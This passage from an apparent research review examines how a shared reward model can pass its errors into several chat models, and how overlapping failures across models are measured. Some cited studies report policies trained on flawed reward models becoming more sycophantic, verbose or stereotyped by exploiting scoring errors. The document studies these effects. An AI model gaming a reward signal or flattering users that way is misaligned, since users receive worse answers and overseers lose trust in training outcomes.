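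Separate reward models trained on the same labels would all learn the bias, so averaging their scores would not remove it. The numbers in the paper are only illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress has changed anyone's preference labels, and they leave measuring the size of the effect in real systems to future work.

### What weakens or strengthens the effect

Developers who share a reward model make many other choices separately. The table shows how two of these choices, the penalty and the use of other rewards, change the outcome in the example with a one-point error.

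| Setting | Odds multiplied by | Policy that would fail 2% of the time | Policy that would fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.65 | 3.3% | 29.2% |
| $\beta = 0.5$, with half the reward from an evaluator without the error | 2.72 | 5.3% | 40.5% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 7.39 | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 22,026 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

**The penalty** has by far the largest effect in this table. At $\beta = 0.1$, both policies fail almost every time and the difference between them disappears. A developer who rescales the scores before training also changes the effective penalty, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

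The length of training matters too, because the formula describes a policy that has reached its optimum, and real training usually stops earlier. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracked policies trained on reward models that generate their verdicts as text. One policy's quality rating reached 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. Two developers who used that reward model but stopped training at different points would have released very different chat models.

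Combining a reward model's scores with **other rewards** dilutes its errors, but only if the other evaluator does not make the same mistakes. The first *Apertus* models, for example, combined Skywork scores with ratings from a language-model judge.

**Later training stages** can make a bad response less likely, but in the ideal case they do not undo the error. Each stage uses the policy from the previous stage as its reference, so the shifts in log-odds add up. If a later stage cuts the odds of the bad response by a factor of 50, the policy that failed 13 percent of the time will fail 0.3 percent of the time. That may be good enough, but with correct scores the rate would have been 0.04 percent. The Amazon team used its Skywork reward model in the last of eight stages, so no later stage could offset that model's errors.

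**The reference policy** determines which of the reward model's errors can affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues analyze a simplified policy trained by policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. They prove that wrong scores have a negligible effect over a given length of training if they apply only to responses that the initial policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. A wrong score is also usually harmless if it is still below the policy's average score, because training does not favor such a response.

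Some reward model errors help training. A policy that often produces a mediocre response and seldom an excellent one can get stuck on the mediocre one for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score steers the policy away from it. The same error could therefore harm one chat model, help another and leave a third unchanged.

Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how much a policy improved, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after adjustments for harmless errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies one reason. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy writes, that policy learns slowly, however accurate the scores are. The spread of scores depends on the policy, so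 two developers' policies may learn from the same reward model at different speeds.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may also overrate the writing style of its own base model, which could inflate the scores of policies from the same family regardless of the quality of their responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that reward models favor back to their base models.

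**The prompts** matter because a chat model uses one set of weights for all of them, while the formula treats each prompt separately. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines this in training where a program checks the answers. When the program accepted a certain kind of wrong answer on every prompt, training made that answer more common. When the program rejected it on some prompts, and the policy initially gave it about equally often on all of them, training suppressed it on every prompt. If reward models behave similarly, a general error such as a preference for long responses should pass into policies more reliably than one confined to a few subjects. Chat models trained on different prompts would then share the general errors and fewer of the narrow ones.

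When a reward model scores new responses throughout training, the policy can move toward an error step by step, because the reward model rewards each step. If the reward model only labels pairs from a fixed collection, it can pass on only its errors about those responses. The labels also record which response scored higher, but not by how much.

Labelled pairs can transmit a bias even without a separate reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a chat model that tended to use the word "AI" in its better responses when a prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 ranked the responses for quality, and the researchers used the rankings to train the model further. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19 percent to almost 100 percent with PPO. It rose just as far with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly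 on labelled pairs. Best-of-16 raised it from 20 to 60 percent.

### Experiments that follow a bias into the policy

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of how bias passes from preference labels to chat models. They added a gender bias to the labels and tracked it through the reward models into Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

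Each prompt described a person and asked which of two occupations would suit them better. Women held at least 90 percent of the positions in one and at most 10 percent in the other. Every description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. A model that ignored the name would follow the stereotype exactly half the time.

The researchers started with 400 preference pairs that the chat model itself had ranked. Wherever the preferred response went against the stereotype, they reversed the label with probability $q$, using six values of $q$ from 0 to 1. The share of labels that followed the stereotype was 52 to 58 percent at $q = 0$, depending on the chat model, and 100 percent at $q = 1$.

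They then fine-tuned five public reward models on the altered labels: three from Skywork's second generation, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, and one from OpenAssistant. Each reward model chose between two responses to each of 2,000 new prompts, and the researchers trained a chat model on its choices and 210 general examples. Five reward models, six values of $q$ and three chat models make 90 combinations.

The chat models learned the bias. As $q$ rose, their job recommendations followed the stereotype substantially more often in test cases kept out of training. The bias also spread to a different task. When asked to recommend one of two films to a friend, the models increasingly chose the one that people of the friend's gender had rated more highly. The pattern was similar for all three chat models.

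Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the problem. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, showed no consistent decline as the bias increased.

Gaebler and colleagues ran the same test with a more transparent reward model, which adds up a language model's ratings on 89 written criteria. Chat models trained on its choices changed little, whatever the value of $q$. One criterion covers treating people differently because of their gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype. Whether a bias in the labels reaches the chat models therefore depends partly on what the reward model can represent.

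This is strong evidence that biased labels can bias several chat models through several reward models, but it does not directly test a shared checkpoint, because the researchers made the labels and fine-tuned the reward models separately for each chat model. They ran each setting once and trained on selected responses rather than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might transmit more or less of the bias.

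In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to train two policies by reinforcement learning. This reward model has a marked bias toward style. On a test made of pairs in which style conflicts with human preference, its ranking matched people's only 20.3 percent of the time. Four of the five reward models in the study scored below 40 percent on this test.

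The researchers also made a corrected version of the reward model. They changed only the final layer, which outputs the score, to make it less sensitive to traits such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses.

| Policy | Stage | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 | 4.24 |
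| | Original reward model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 | 4.29 |
| | Corrected reward model | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 | 3.85 |
| | Original reward model | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 | 4.02 |
| | Corrected reward model | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 | 4.01 |

The formula compares training with the reward model's error to training without it. Training with the corrected reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the latter. Verbosity after training with the original reward model differs from verbosity after training with the corrected one by 0.16 in the Qwen policy and 0.15 in the Llama policy. These gaps are much closer to each other than the increases from before to after training with the original reward model, which were 0.21 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama.

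If the verbosity figures are shares of responses, the original reward model raised the log-odds of a needlessly long response by 0.72 in one policy and 0.65 in the other, close to the equal shifts the formula predicts. The Llama policy would have become less wordy with better scores, so comparing it with its starting point does not reveal most of the damage. The sycophancy shifts, 0.74 and 1.39, fit the prediction less well, but they are calculated from very small rounded figures. Two policies and one judge are too few to establish a rule.

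Hahm and colleagues tested whether biased preference data alone could affect models without any planted link between quality and the word "AI". They trained new reward models on preference data from their altered model, then used them to train two clean chat models with PPO. When response quality peaked, the share of responses containing the word had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. The two chat models had separate reward models but shared the preference data. A small amount of such data may be enough, since in a separate test with best-of-n, the bias appeared when only 5 percent of the pairs linked the word to the better response.

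The same study shows that a trait can spread during training even when the reward model is not faulty. Hahm and colleagues confirmed that four public reward models, including one from Skywork, did not favor the word "AI" when two responses were otherwise similar. Best-of-n with these reward models still made the word more common in the altered model's output, because that model's better responses contained it. Chat models built on the same base model might share such a link between quality and some unwanted habit, and any competent reward model would then strengthen the habit in all of them.

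Retraining the reward model can help. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new preference labels on the trained policy's responses, added them to the data and trained a new reward model. By the fifth round, this had suppressed most of the increase in the word's use, though quality also improved more slowly. Developers who download a fixed checkpoint don't get this correction unless they collect new labels and retrain the reward model themselves.

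## How outcome homogenization is measured across chat models

Two chat models can pick up the same bias to the same degree from a reward model and still fail on different prompts. A user who gets a poor answer from one can then turn to the other. To measure outcome homogenization, researchers need results from several models on the same prompts and an estimate of how much their failures would overlap by chance.

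### From job applicants to prompts

Bommasani and colleagues supplied the first formal definitions, with hiring as their running example. Let $F^i_j$ be 1 if decision-maker $i$ fails individual $j$, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of decision-maker $i$ is the average over all individuals:

$$f_i = \mathbb{E}_j[F^i_j].$$

An individual suffers a systemic failure when all $k$ decision-makers fail them. The rate of systemic failure is

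$$S = \mathbb{E}_j\left[F^1_j \times F^2_j \times \dots \times F^k_j\right],$$

and the homogenization ratio divides it by the rate that independent failures would produce:

$$H = \frac{S}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k}.$$

A value of 1 means that systemic failures are as common as independence predicts, and 0 means that there are none.

For chat models, the models are the decision-makers, prompts or users are the individuals, and a failure is a wrong, harmful or biased response. Suppose three chat models answer the same 1,000 prompts, a judge grades every answer from 1 to 10, and any grade below 5 counts as a failure. Each model fails 100 prompts, and all three fail the same 40. If their failures were independent, all three would be expected to fail the same 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the prompts, or one prompt. The observed rate is 0.04, so H is 0.04 / 0.001 = 40. Its maximum here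 is 100, reached if all three models fail the same 100 prompts.

The result depends on both the failure threshold and the judge. If the researchers counted only grades below 3 as failures and each model then failed 20 prompts, the maximum H would be 2,500. If the three models failed independently, with one systemic failure and an H of 1, a judge that wrongly marked 10 more prompts as failures for all three would raise H to about 8. A judge that shares the reward model's errors can instead hide systemic failures, because it gives good grades to the responses that training with the reward model led the chat models to overproduce.

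When the individuals are users, researchers must also decide how many poor answers amount to a failure. For example, a model might count as failing a user if it answers more than a tenth of that user's prompts badly. Few people use every chat model, so Bommasani and colleagues offer a more general ratio. The numerator is the share of users failed by every model they tried. The denominator is the product of the failure rates of the models each user tried, averaged over users.

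Their group version measures whether the same kinds of people do badly everywhere. With $f_{i,g}$ for model $i$'s failure rate on group $g$, and weights $W(g)$ that add up to 1, it is

$$H_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_g W(g)\, f_{1,g} \times \dots \times f_{k,g}}{f_1 \times \dots \times f_k}.$$

The choice of group weights can change whether the ratio shows homogenization. Suppose three models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts, 200 of them in Swahili, and each model fails 30 percent of the Swahili prompts and 5 percent of the rest, or 10 percent overall. The ratio is 27 if all the weight goes to the worst-served group and 13.6 if the groups are weighted equally. The paper's third scheme weights groups by frequency, but it raises each group's share to the power of the number of models. Here that cuts the Swahili group's weight from 20 to 1.5 percent and the ratio to 0.54, which looks like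 no homogenization. Weighting by the unmodified shares would give 5.5.

A group ratio can also miss overlap completely, because it stays at 1 when failures fall evenly on every group, even if all the models fail the same individuals. Researchers need the ratio mainly for records of real conversations, where privacy rules may prevent them from following one person across several services. With open chat models, they can send the same prompts to every model and measure overlap prompt by prompt.

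### Rare failures and rising ceilings

H is unstable because it divides by an expected count that is often tiny. In the example, the expected count under independence is one systemic failure. Three independent models would produce no systemic failures about 37 percent of the time, giving an H of 0, and three or more about 8 percent of the time, giving an H of at least 3. Even with the 40 observed failures, the 95 percent interval for H is about 30 to 54, assuming the models' failure rates are known.

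A single systemic failure raises H more as the number of models grows. If five models each fail 10 percent of prompts, independence predicts 0.01 systemic failures per 1,000 prompts, so one systemic failure in 1,000 prompts gives an H of 100. With ten models at the same failure rate, it gives an H of 10 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn that systemic failures are sensitive and their trends unstable even in tightly controlled experiments, and they averaged their data-sharing results over 25 trials.

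The ceiling rises as well. Systemic failures cannot outnumber the failures of the best model, so the largest possible H is the lowest failure rate divided by the product of all of them. If every model has failure rate $f$, this comes to

$$H_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{k-1}.$$

If each model fails 10 percent of the time, the maximum H is 10 for two models, 100 for three and 10,000 for five. An H of 40 is therefore impossible for two models, fairly high for three and far below the maximum for five.

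Real systems show how misleading a bare H can be. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for recognizing facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of reviews, with three suppliers for each task. The failure rates they published give these values for four of their eleven datasets:

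| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | Systemic failure | H | Ceiling of H | H as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 4.1 | 9.8 | 42% |
| SHOP (reviews) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 43 | 86 | 50% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 260 | 494 | 53% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 207 | 1,550 | 13% |

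H is more than 60 times higher on FLUENT than on FER+, largely because the speech systems make fewer mistakes. On both datasets, roughly half of the best system's failures are systemic. H is similar on FLUENT and AMNIST, but on AMNIST only about an eighth of the best system's failures are systemic.

The last column gives the share of the best system's failures that every other system repeats. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this equals MinExp, an alternative measure in Bommasani's paper. The paper suggests MinExp for products that people choose between, such as voice assistants, where one good option may be enough. Chat models are also products of this kind. In the worked example the value is 0.4, so a user who gets a bad answer from one of the three models has a 40 percent chance that the other two would fail as well. If the models failed independently, the chance would be 1 percent. MinExp is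 harder to interpret alone because its value under independence changes with accuracy. For three independent models that each fail half of all prompts, it would be 25 percent. H and MinExp are therefore most informative when reported together with the failure rates.

Counting only failures by every model also becomes less useful as the group grows, because a single success is enough to prevent a systemic failure. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that exclusion by all of them was rare, although the models were clearly similar. Hardly anyone tries 50 chat models, so averaging over many groups of two or three would come closer to what a user experiences.

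### Difficult prompts as a rival explanation

Some prompts are hard for every chat model, so even models with nothing in common would fail together more often than the expected rate in the denominator of H. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they guarded against bugs by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that this method relies on independently developed programs also failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled what happens when failures are not independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their key idea as the varying difficulty of the demands a program receives.

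The mathematics is short. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that a model fails prompt $x$, and suppose two models fail independently once the prompt is given. The rate at which both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[d(x)^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[d(x)]\right)^2 + \text{Var}[d(x)].$$

The first term on the right is the expected rate used in H. The second term is positive whenever prompts differ in difficulty, so H exceeds 1 even when the models share no components.

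Toups and colleagues worked out a simple case with two kinds of prompt. A share $\alpha$ of the prompts is hard, and each model's failure rate there is $1+\Delta$ times its overall rate. Its rate on the easy prompts is lower, so that the overall rate stays the same. If $k$ models otherwise fail independently, dividing their rate of joint failure by the product of their failure rates gives

$$H = \alpha(1+\Delta)^k + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\Delta}{1-\alpha}\right)^k.$$

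Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts in the worked example are hard and each model fails 60 percent of them. Each model must then fail about 4.4 percent of the other 900 for its overall failure rate to be 10 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\Delta$ at 5, the formula gives an H of about 22. Difficulty alone would produce about 22 of the 40 systemic failures.

That is roughly half of the 40, counted in prompts. Measured as a ratio, difficulty explains more, because it multiplies the expected rate by 22, while whatever the models share multiplies it by only another 1.8. Toups and colleagues found the same ambiguity with FER+, where ten people had labelled each face. Excess failure was greatest on faces whose emotion the labellers agreed about when it was measured as a ratio, but on faces they disagreed about when it was measured as a difference.

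The assumed difficulty also matters a lot. If each model failed just under 74 percent of the hard prompts, difficulty would account for all 40. When Toups and colleagues fitted their two-kind model to the eleven datasets, $\alpha$ was mostly 0.2 or 0.3 and $\Delta$ was between 1 and 4. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\Delta = 2.5$, the middle of those ranges, difficulty would produce an H of about 11 for three models. They consider such values quite extreme, since about a quarter of all cases would have to be about 3.5 times as hard as average.

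They prefer not to correct for difficulty in their main results. A case that is hard for one class of models can be easy for another, or for people, so the correction would depend on whose difficulty is used. Models might also all struggle with a prompt because they share a flaw in their training data. In their data, human difficulty explained only part of the overlap. Some faces that all or most labellers agreed on were still misclassified by every system. In a set of 656 skin images, two diagnostic models showed no excess overlap on images that two dermatologists had both diagnosed correctly, but a clear excess on images that both had got wrong.

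Toups and colleagues add that the cause makes no difference to a person whom every system fails. This is a good reason to report the uncorrected H when describing harm to users. But the uncorrected H can't show that a shared reward model is responsible, because it doesn't separate the reward model's effect from that of difficulty.

### The choice of null model

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this problem is general. Any measure of excess agreement depends on a null model, which is an assumption about how often independent systems would agree. They argue that the choice of null model and the population of models and questions determine how much monoculture a study finds.

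Their preferred null models come from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to analyze exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the version that Jo and colleagues use, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i \theta_j + b_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability.

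For example, suppose two models with abilities 0 and 1 answer an easy question with $b = 1$ and a hard one with $b = -1$, with $a = 1$ for both. The weaker model gets the easy question wrong 16 percent of the time and the hard one 84 percent of the time. The stronger model gets them wrong 2 and 50 percent of the time. If the models answer independently, both are wrong on 0.4 percent of attempts at the easy question and 42 percent of attempts at the hard one, or 21 percent on average. A null model based only on their average error rates, 50 and 26 percent, would predict 13 percent, and the gap would appear as excess agreement.

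After fitting such a model, Jo and colleagues subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They check whether these differences are correlated between chat models. A positive correlation means two chat models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty can explain.

Their first experiment used 72 language models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a benchmark collection, and 451 models on 11,994 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared four null models. Two came from earlier studies, one led by Elliot Kim and the other by Shashwat Goel, which had found that language models agree more than expected by chance. The third used item response theory with the same parameters for every question, and the fourth let those parameters vary by question. Under the fourth, the excess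 correlation virtually disappeared on HELM. On Hugging Face, some remained, but it was weaker than under the other null models.

The HELM results do not establish that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues say that these models may all come from similar training pipelines, in which case the questions they all get wrong would look hard, and more varied models would be needed to expose the shared weakness. The Hugging Face results were more informative. When the researchers allowed two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters. These did not follow overall accuracy or subject matter, but corresponded better to the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues therefore accept that there is some monoculture on the leaderboard. Developers and families differ in many ways besides their reward models, so this result does not show which shared component is responsible.

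A sufficiently flexible null model can account for any agreement. In the worked example, the 1,000 prompts can be sorted into at most eight types by which of the three chat models fail them. Within each type, every model's result is certain, so no correlation is left. The 40 systemic failures become a type of prompt that is hard for all three models. Jo and colleagues prove that the same method works for any number of models. They also used item response theory with up to 64 kinds of ability, and the unexplained correlations on both datasets shrank toward zero.

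Researchers therefore can't use statistical fit to determine which null model is right. Jo and colleagues advise them to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which sources of agreement count as expected, and then to check whether the result holds under every reasonable null model. For a study of reward models, the expected sources would be ability, prompt difficulty and a common base model. The null model must account for these without also accounting for the effect of the reward model.

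They also found no settled null model for free text, which is what chat models produce and where two answers can agree in content, style or structure. Grading each response as pass or fail avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish three models that fail in different ways from three that give the same bad answer.

### The choice of models

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues varied the set of models, using HELM and a census dataset on which 57 models predicted people's incomes. Estimates of monoculture were least reliable when the models were in fact alike. If every model gives the same answers, a question they all miss could be very hard, or the models could share a flaw, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The fitting procedure accounted for the agreement by question difficulty, rating the questions as extremely hard or extremely easy.

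They also prove that a more varied population limits how far the estimated abilities and difficulties can drift without noticeably changing the predictions. The bound on this drift is inversely proportional to the square root of a measure of variety, so quadrupling that measure halves the bound.

Estimates of question difficulty can hide the harm from shared reward models, which is a serious problem for research on them. Suppose every chat model in a study learned from the same reward model, which overrates confident wrong answers to questions about medicines. All of the chat models would do badly on those questions, so the questions would count as hard under item response theory, and the results would not show the harm from sharing. The difficulty estimate has to come at least partly from chat models that did not learn from that reward model.

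Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 language models two at a time on ten families of benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match by chance, so that shared errors on a question with one tempting wrong option did not count as evidence of similarity. They also controlled for the two models' average accuracy and the difference between their accuracies.

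Their measure of overlap has two parts that H does not separate. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two chat models each fail 100 prompts, 50 of them in common, and give the same bad answer to 20 of those 50. At least one model fails on 150 prompts, so the first part is 50/150, or one third, and the second is 20/50, or 40 percent. Multiplying the two shows that the models share a wrong answer on about 13 percent of the 150 prompts. The second part is useful for studying reward models, because a scoring error that favors one kind of bad response should make the chat models fail in the same way, not just on the same prompts.

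### A comparison that isolates the reward model

The most direct test would compare chat models that share a reward model with matched chat models that do not. Researchers could take four reference policies from different families and train each one separately with four reward models, keeping the training prompts, the penalty and the length of training the same. That would give 16 chat models and 120 pairs:

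| Base model | Reward model | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 24 | Overlap with a shared reward model |
| Different | Different | 72 | Overlap without one |
| Same | Different | 24 | Overlap from a shared base model |

The key comparison is between the first two rows, within each combination of base models. For a Llama policy and a Qwen policy, for example, there are 4 pairs with the same reward model and 12 with different ones. All 16 pairs combine the same two base models and answer the same prompts, so base-model similarity and prompt difficulty are the same in both groups. If the 4 pairs fail together at a higher rate than the 12, the shared reward model is the likely reason.

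Researchers should also adjust for each chat model's overall failure rate. A poor reward model could make both of its policies worse on prompts of every kind, and they would then fail together more often simply because each failed more often. The adjustment matters because Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can suit one policy much better than another.

The choice of reward models can also separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of shared preference data. Two of the four reward models could be the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork's second generation, which have different weights but were trained on the same preference data. If chat models trained with different versions overlapped almost as much as chat models trained with the same one, the shared data would be the main cause of the overlap, and switching to another checkpoint from the same supplier would help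 little.

The 120 pairs are not independent, since each chat model appears in 15 of them. Tieman and Markou had the same problem with their 703 pairs, so they resampled models instead of pairs when they calculated their margins of error. Here the reward models and base models would need to be resampled in the same way, and the margins would be wide because there are only four of each.

When failures are rare, detecting the effect of a shared reward model requires many prompts. The earlier one-point error, for example, raises two policies' failure rates from 2 to 13 percent on a tenth of all prompts. On 1,000 prompts, the policies would fail together about twice if they shared the reward model and about once if they did not, a difference too small for any study of that size to detect. On 20,000 prompts, the expected counts would be about 42 and 19, which a study could distinguish.

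It takes less work to look first for prompts that one reward model misjudges, by testing it on response pairs with trustworthy labels. Two policies trained on that reward model would fail together on about 17 of 1,000 such prompts. If only one of them had learned from it and the other still failed 2 percent of the time, they would fail together on about 3. This test could show that a shared reward model causes shared failures, but it would exaggerate how often they occur in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a representative sample of prompts.

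Studying released chat models would cost even less, and would reflect the penalties and training data that developers use in practice. Researchers would have to match the models on base model, size and accuracy, and rely on technical reports to identify each developer's reward model. Developers who share a reward model may also share instruction data or training code, so a difference between models that share a reward model and models that don't would be weaker evidence about the reward model's effect than a difference found in a controlled experiment.

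## What experiments with shared data and shared models found

Bommasani and colleagues proposed and tested the component-sharing hypothesis in 2022. The models shared training data in one set of experiments and a general-purpose model in another. Neither set involved a reward model, so any conclusions about reward models drawn from them are inferences, and some results transfer better than others.

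### Models trained on the same data

Bommasani and colleagues used three datasets about people. German Credit covers 1,000 loan contracts, ACS PUMS is a US census survey of 3.6 million people, and LSAC follows 21,790 American law students. Each dataset supports two or three prediction tasks. The census tasks, for example, are to predict whether a person has a job, how their income compares with the poverty line, and whether they have health insurance.

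The researchers trained one model per task and counted each wrong prediction as a failure. A systemic failure meant that every task's model was wrong about the same person. With chat models, by contrast, several systems attempt the same task.

They compared two ways of choosing the training data. In the "fixed" setting, all the models learned from the same n people. In the "disjoint" setting, each model learned from its own n people, drawn at random from the same population. With three tasks and an n of 1,000, the fixed setting would use 1,000 people in total and the disjoint setting 3,000. Each model gets the same amount of data in both settings, so its accuracy should be about the same.

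Accuracy was nearly identical in the two settings, but the fixed setting generally produced more homogenization, measured by H, the ratio of observed to expected systemic failure. The pattern held across the three datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the component-sharing hypothesis. It adds that many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that give different predictions for individuals, but that standard training often does not produce this diversity unless developers aim for it.

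In some runs, though, the disjoint models were as homogeneous as the fixed ones, or more so. The gap was widest with small training sets and tended to close as the sets grew, because two large samples from the same population are much alike.

Homogenization was also consistently greater for individuals than for racial groups. In the census data, the group measure stayed near 1 and barely changed with the amount of training data, while the individual measure was higher and varied more. An audit that measured homogenization only by racial group would have missed most of it.

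Two developers who train their own reward models on the same preference pairs are in something like the fixed setting. If they use different pairs from the same pool of annotators, they are closer to the disjoint one. The experiment isolates only the shared error that comes from which people happened to be sampled, which should be small in a dataset as large as Skywork's 26 million pairs. Consistent bias among the annotators is probably the greater danger in large preference datasets, but the comparison could not detect it because it would affect both settings equally.

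### Models adapted from the same foundation model

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues used two: CLIP, which learned from images and text from the web, and RoBERTa, a language model. They adapted each using several methods that change the original model to different degrees. If sharing a foundation model causes homogenization, the methods that change it less should produce more homogenization.

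| Method | What training changes | Predicted rank for homogenization | Rank with images | Rank with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Only a new output layer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BitFit | The output layer and 0.08% of the original parameters | 2 | Not tested | 2 (tied) |
| Finetuning | All parameters | 3 | 3 | 2 (tied) |
| Training from scratch | All parameters, from a random start | 4 | 1 | Not tested |

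The image tasks were to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. The researchers had also tried eyeglasses and neckties, but models made so few mistakes on these that no photograph was misclassified on all four tasks. The text tasks used four unrelated collections, including film reviews and news articles. No individual appears in all four, so the researchers could measure overlap only for groups of texts, sorted by whether they mentioned women or men.

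Surprisingly, the image models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, even though they shared no foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only data they had seen. CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied collection, which may have kept the models built on it from learning the same quirks. If so, the models trained from scratch were alike because they shared a narrow dataset, and sharing a broad model reduced homogenization.

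Among models that shared a foundation model, probing produced more homogenization than finetuning for both images and text, as predicted. However, the proportion of shared parameters did not fully explain this pattern. BitFit leaves 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, but its results resembled those of finetuning, which can change all of them.

How developers use a component can therefore matter more than whether they share it. By analogy, a shared reward model should homogenize chat models most when its scores directly determine the output, as in best-of-n sampling, or when training only weakly penalizes departures from the starting model. A strong penalty lets each model keep more of its own behavior.

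The result for training from scratch also suggests that chat models could fail together more often if several developers stopped using a popular checkpoint and each trained a reward model on the same small public dataset. Their reward models would have different weights but might share that dataset's quirks.

Both analogies are loose. A foundation model's weights become part of each system built on it, but a reward model affects a policy only through its scores. The image experiments also covered just two tasks, with five training runs per method.

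### Language models that make the same mistakes

Later studies have mostly examined existing models. This covers far more systems than an experiment can, but it makes the cause of any similarity harder to establish. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on HELM, where questions have four options, and 349 on Hugging Face, where most have ten. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

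When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Some pairs made almost identical mistakes. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong.

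Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 75.5 percent of mistakes on a four-option question went to one tempting answer and the rest were split evenly between the other two wrong answers, two unrelated models would also agree 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Jo and colleagues raise a related objection about question difficulty. On HELM, difficulty accounted for nearly all the excess correlation they tested for.

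Comparing pairs of models with one another is more informative than comparing them all with chance. Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how agreement on wrong answers varies with what two models have in common. The table adds up their coefficients, starting from two models of average accuracy from different developers.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for the starting pair | 39.8% | 60.2% |
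| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models with shared origins make more similar errors, which fits the component-sharing hypothesis. But accurate models also make the same mistakes when their origins differ. On Hugging Face, the regression predicts 54 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture. It predicts the same agreement for two models with different developers and architectures if each is two standard deviations above average in accuracy. Developers who each choose the best available components could therefore end up with models that make similar errors, even if they share no components.

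A third dataset gave a similar result for accuracy. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings to get each model's errors. Models that tracked the human ratings more closely had more strongly correlated errors. Having the same developer made no statistically significant difference, though there were only 190 pairs of models.

These results do not isolate the effect of reward models, because two models from one developer may share pretraining data, instruction data and training code as well as a reward model, and the regressions do not separate these. Multiple-choice tests are also poorly suited to detecting a reward model's influence. In the Amazon project, training with the Skywork reward model greatly improved creative writing but hardly changed scores on mathematics and instruction following.

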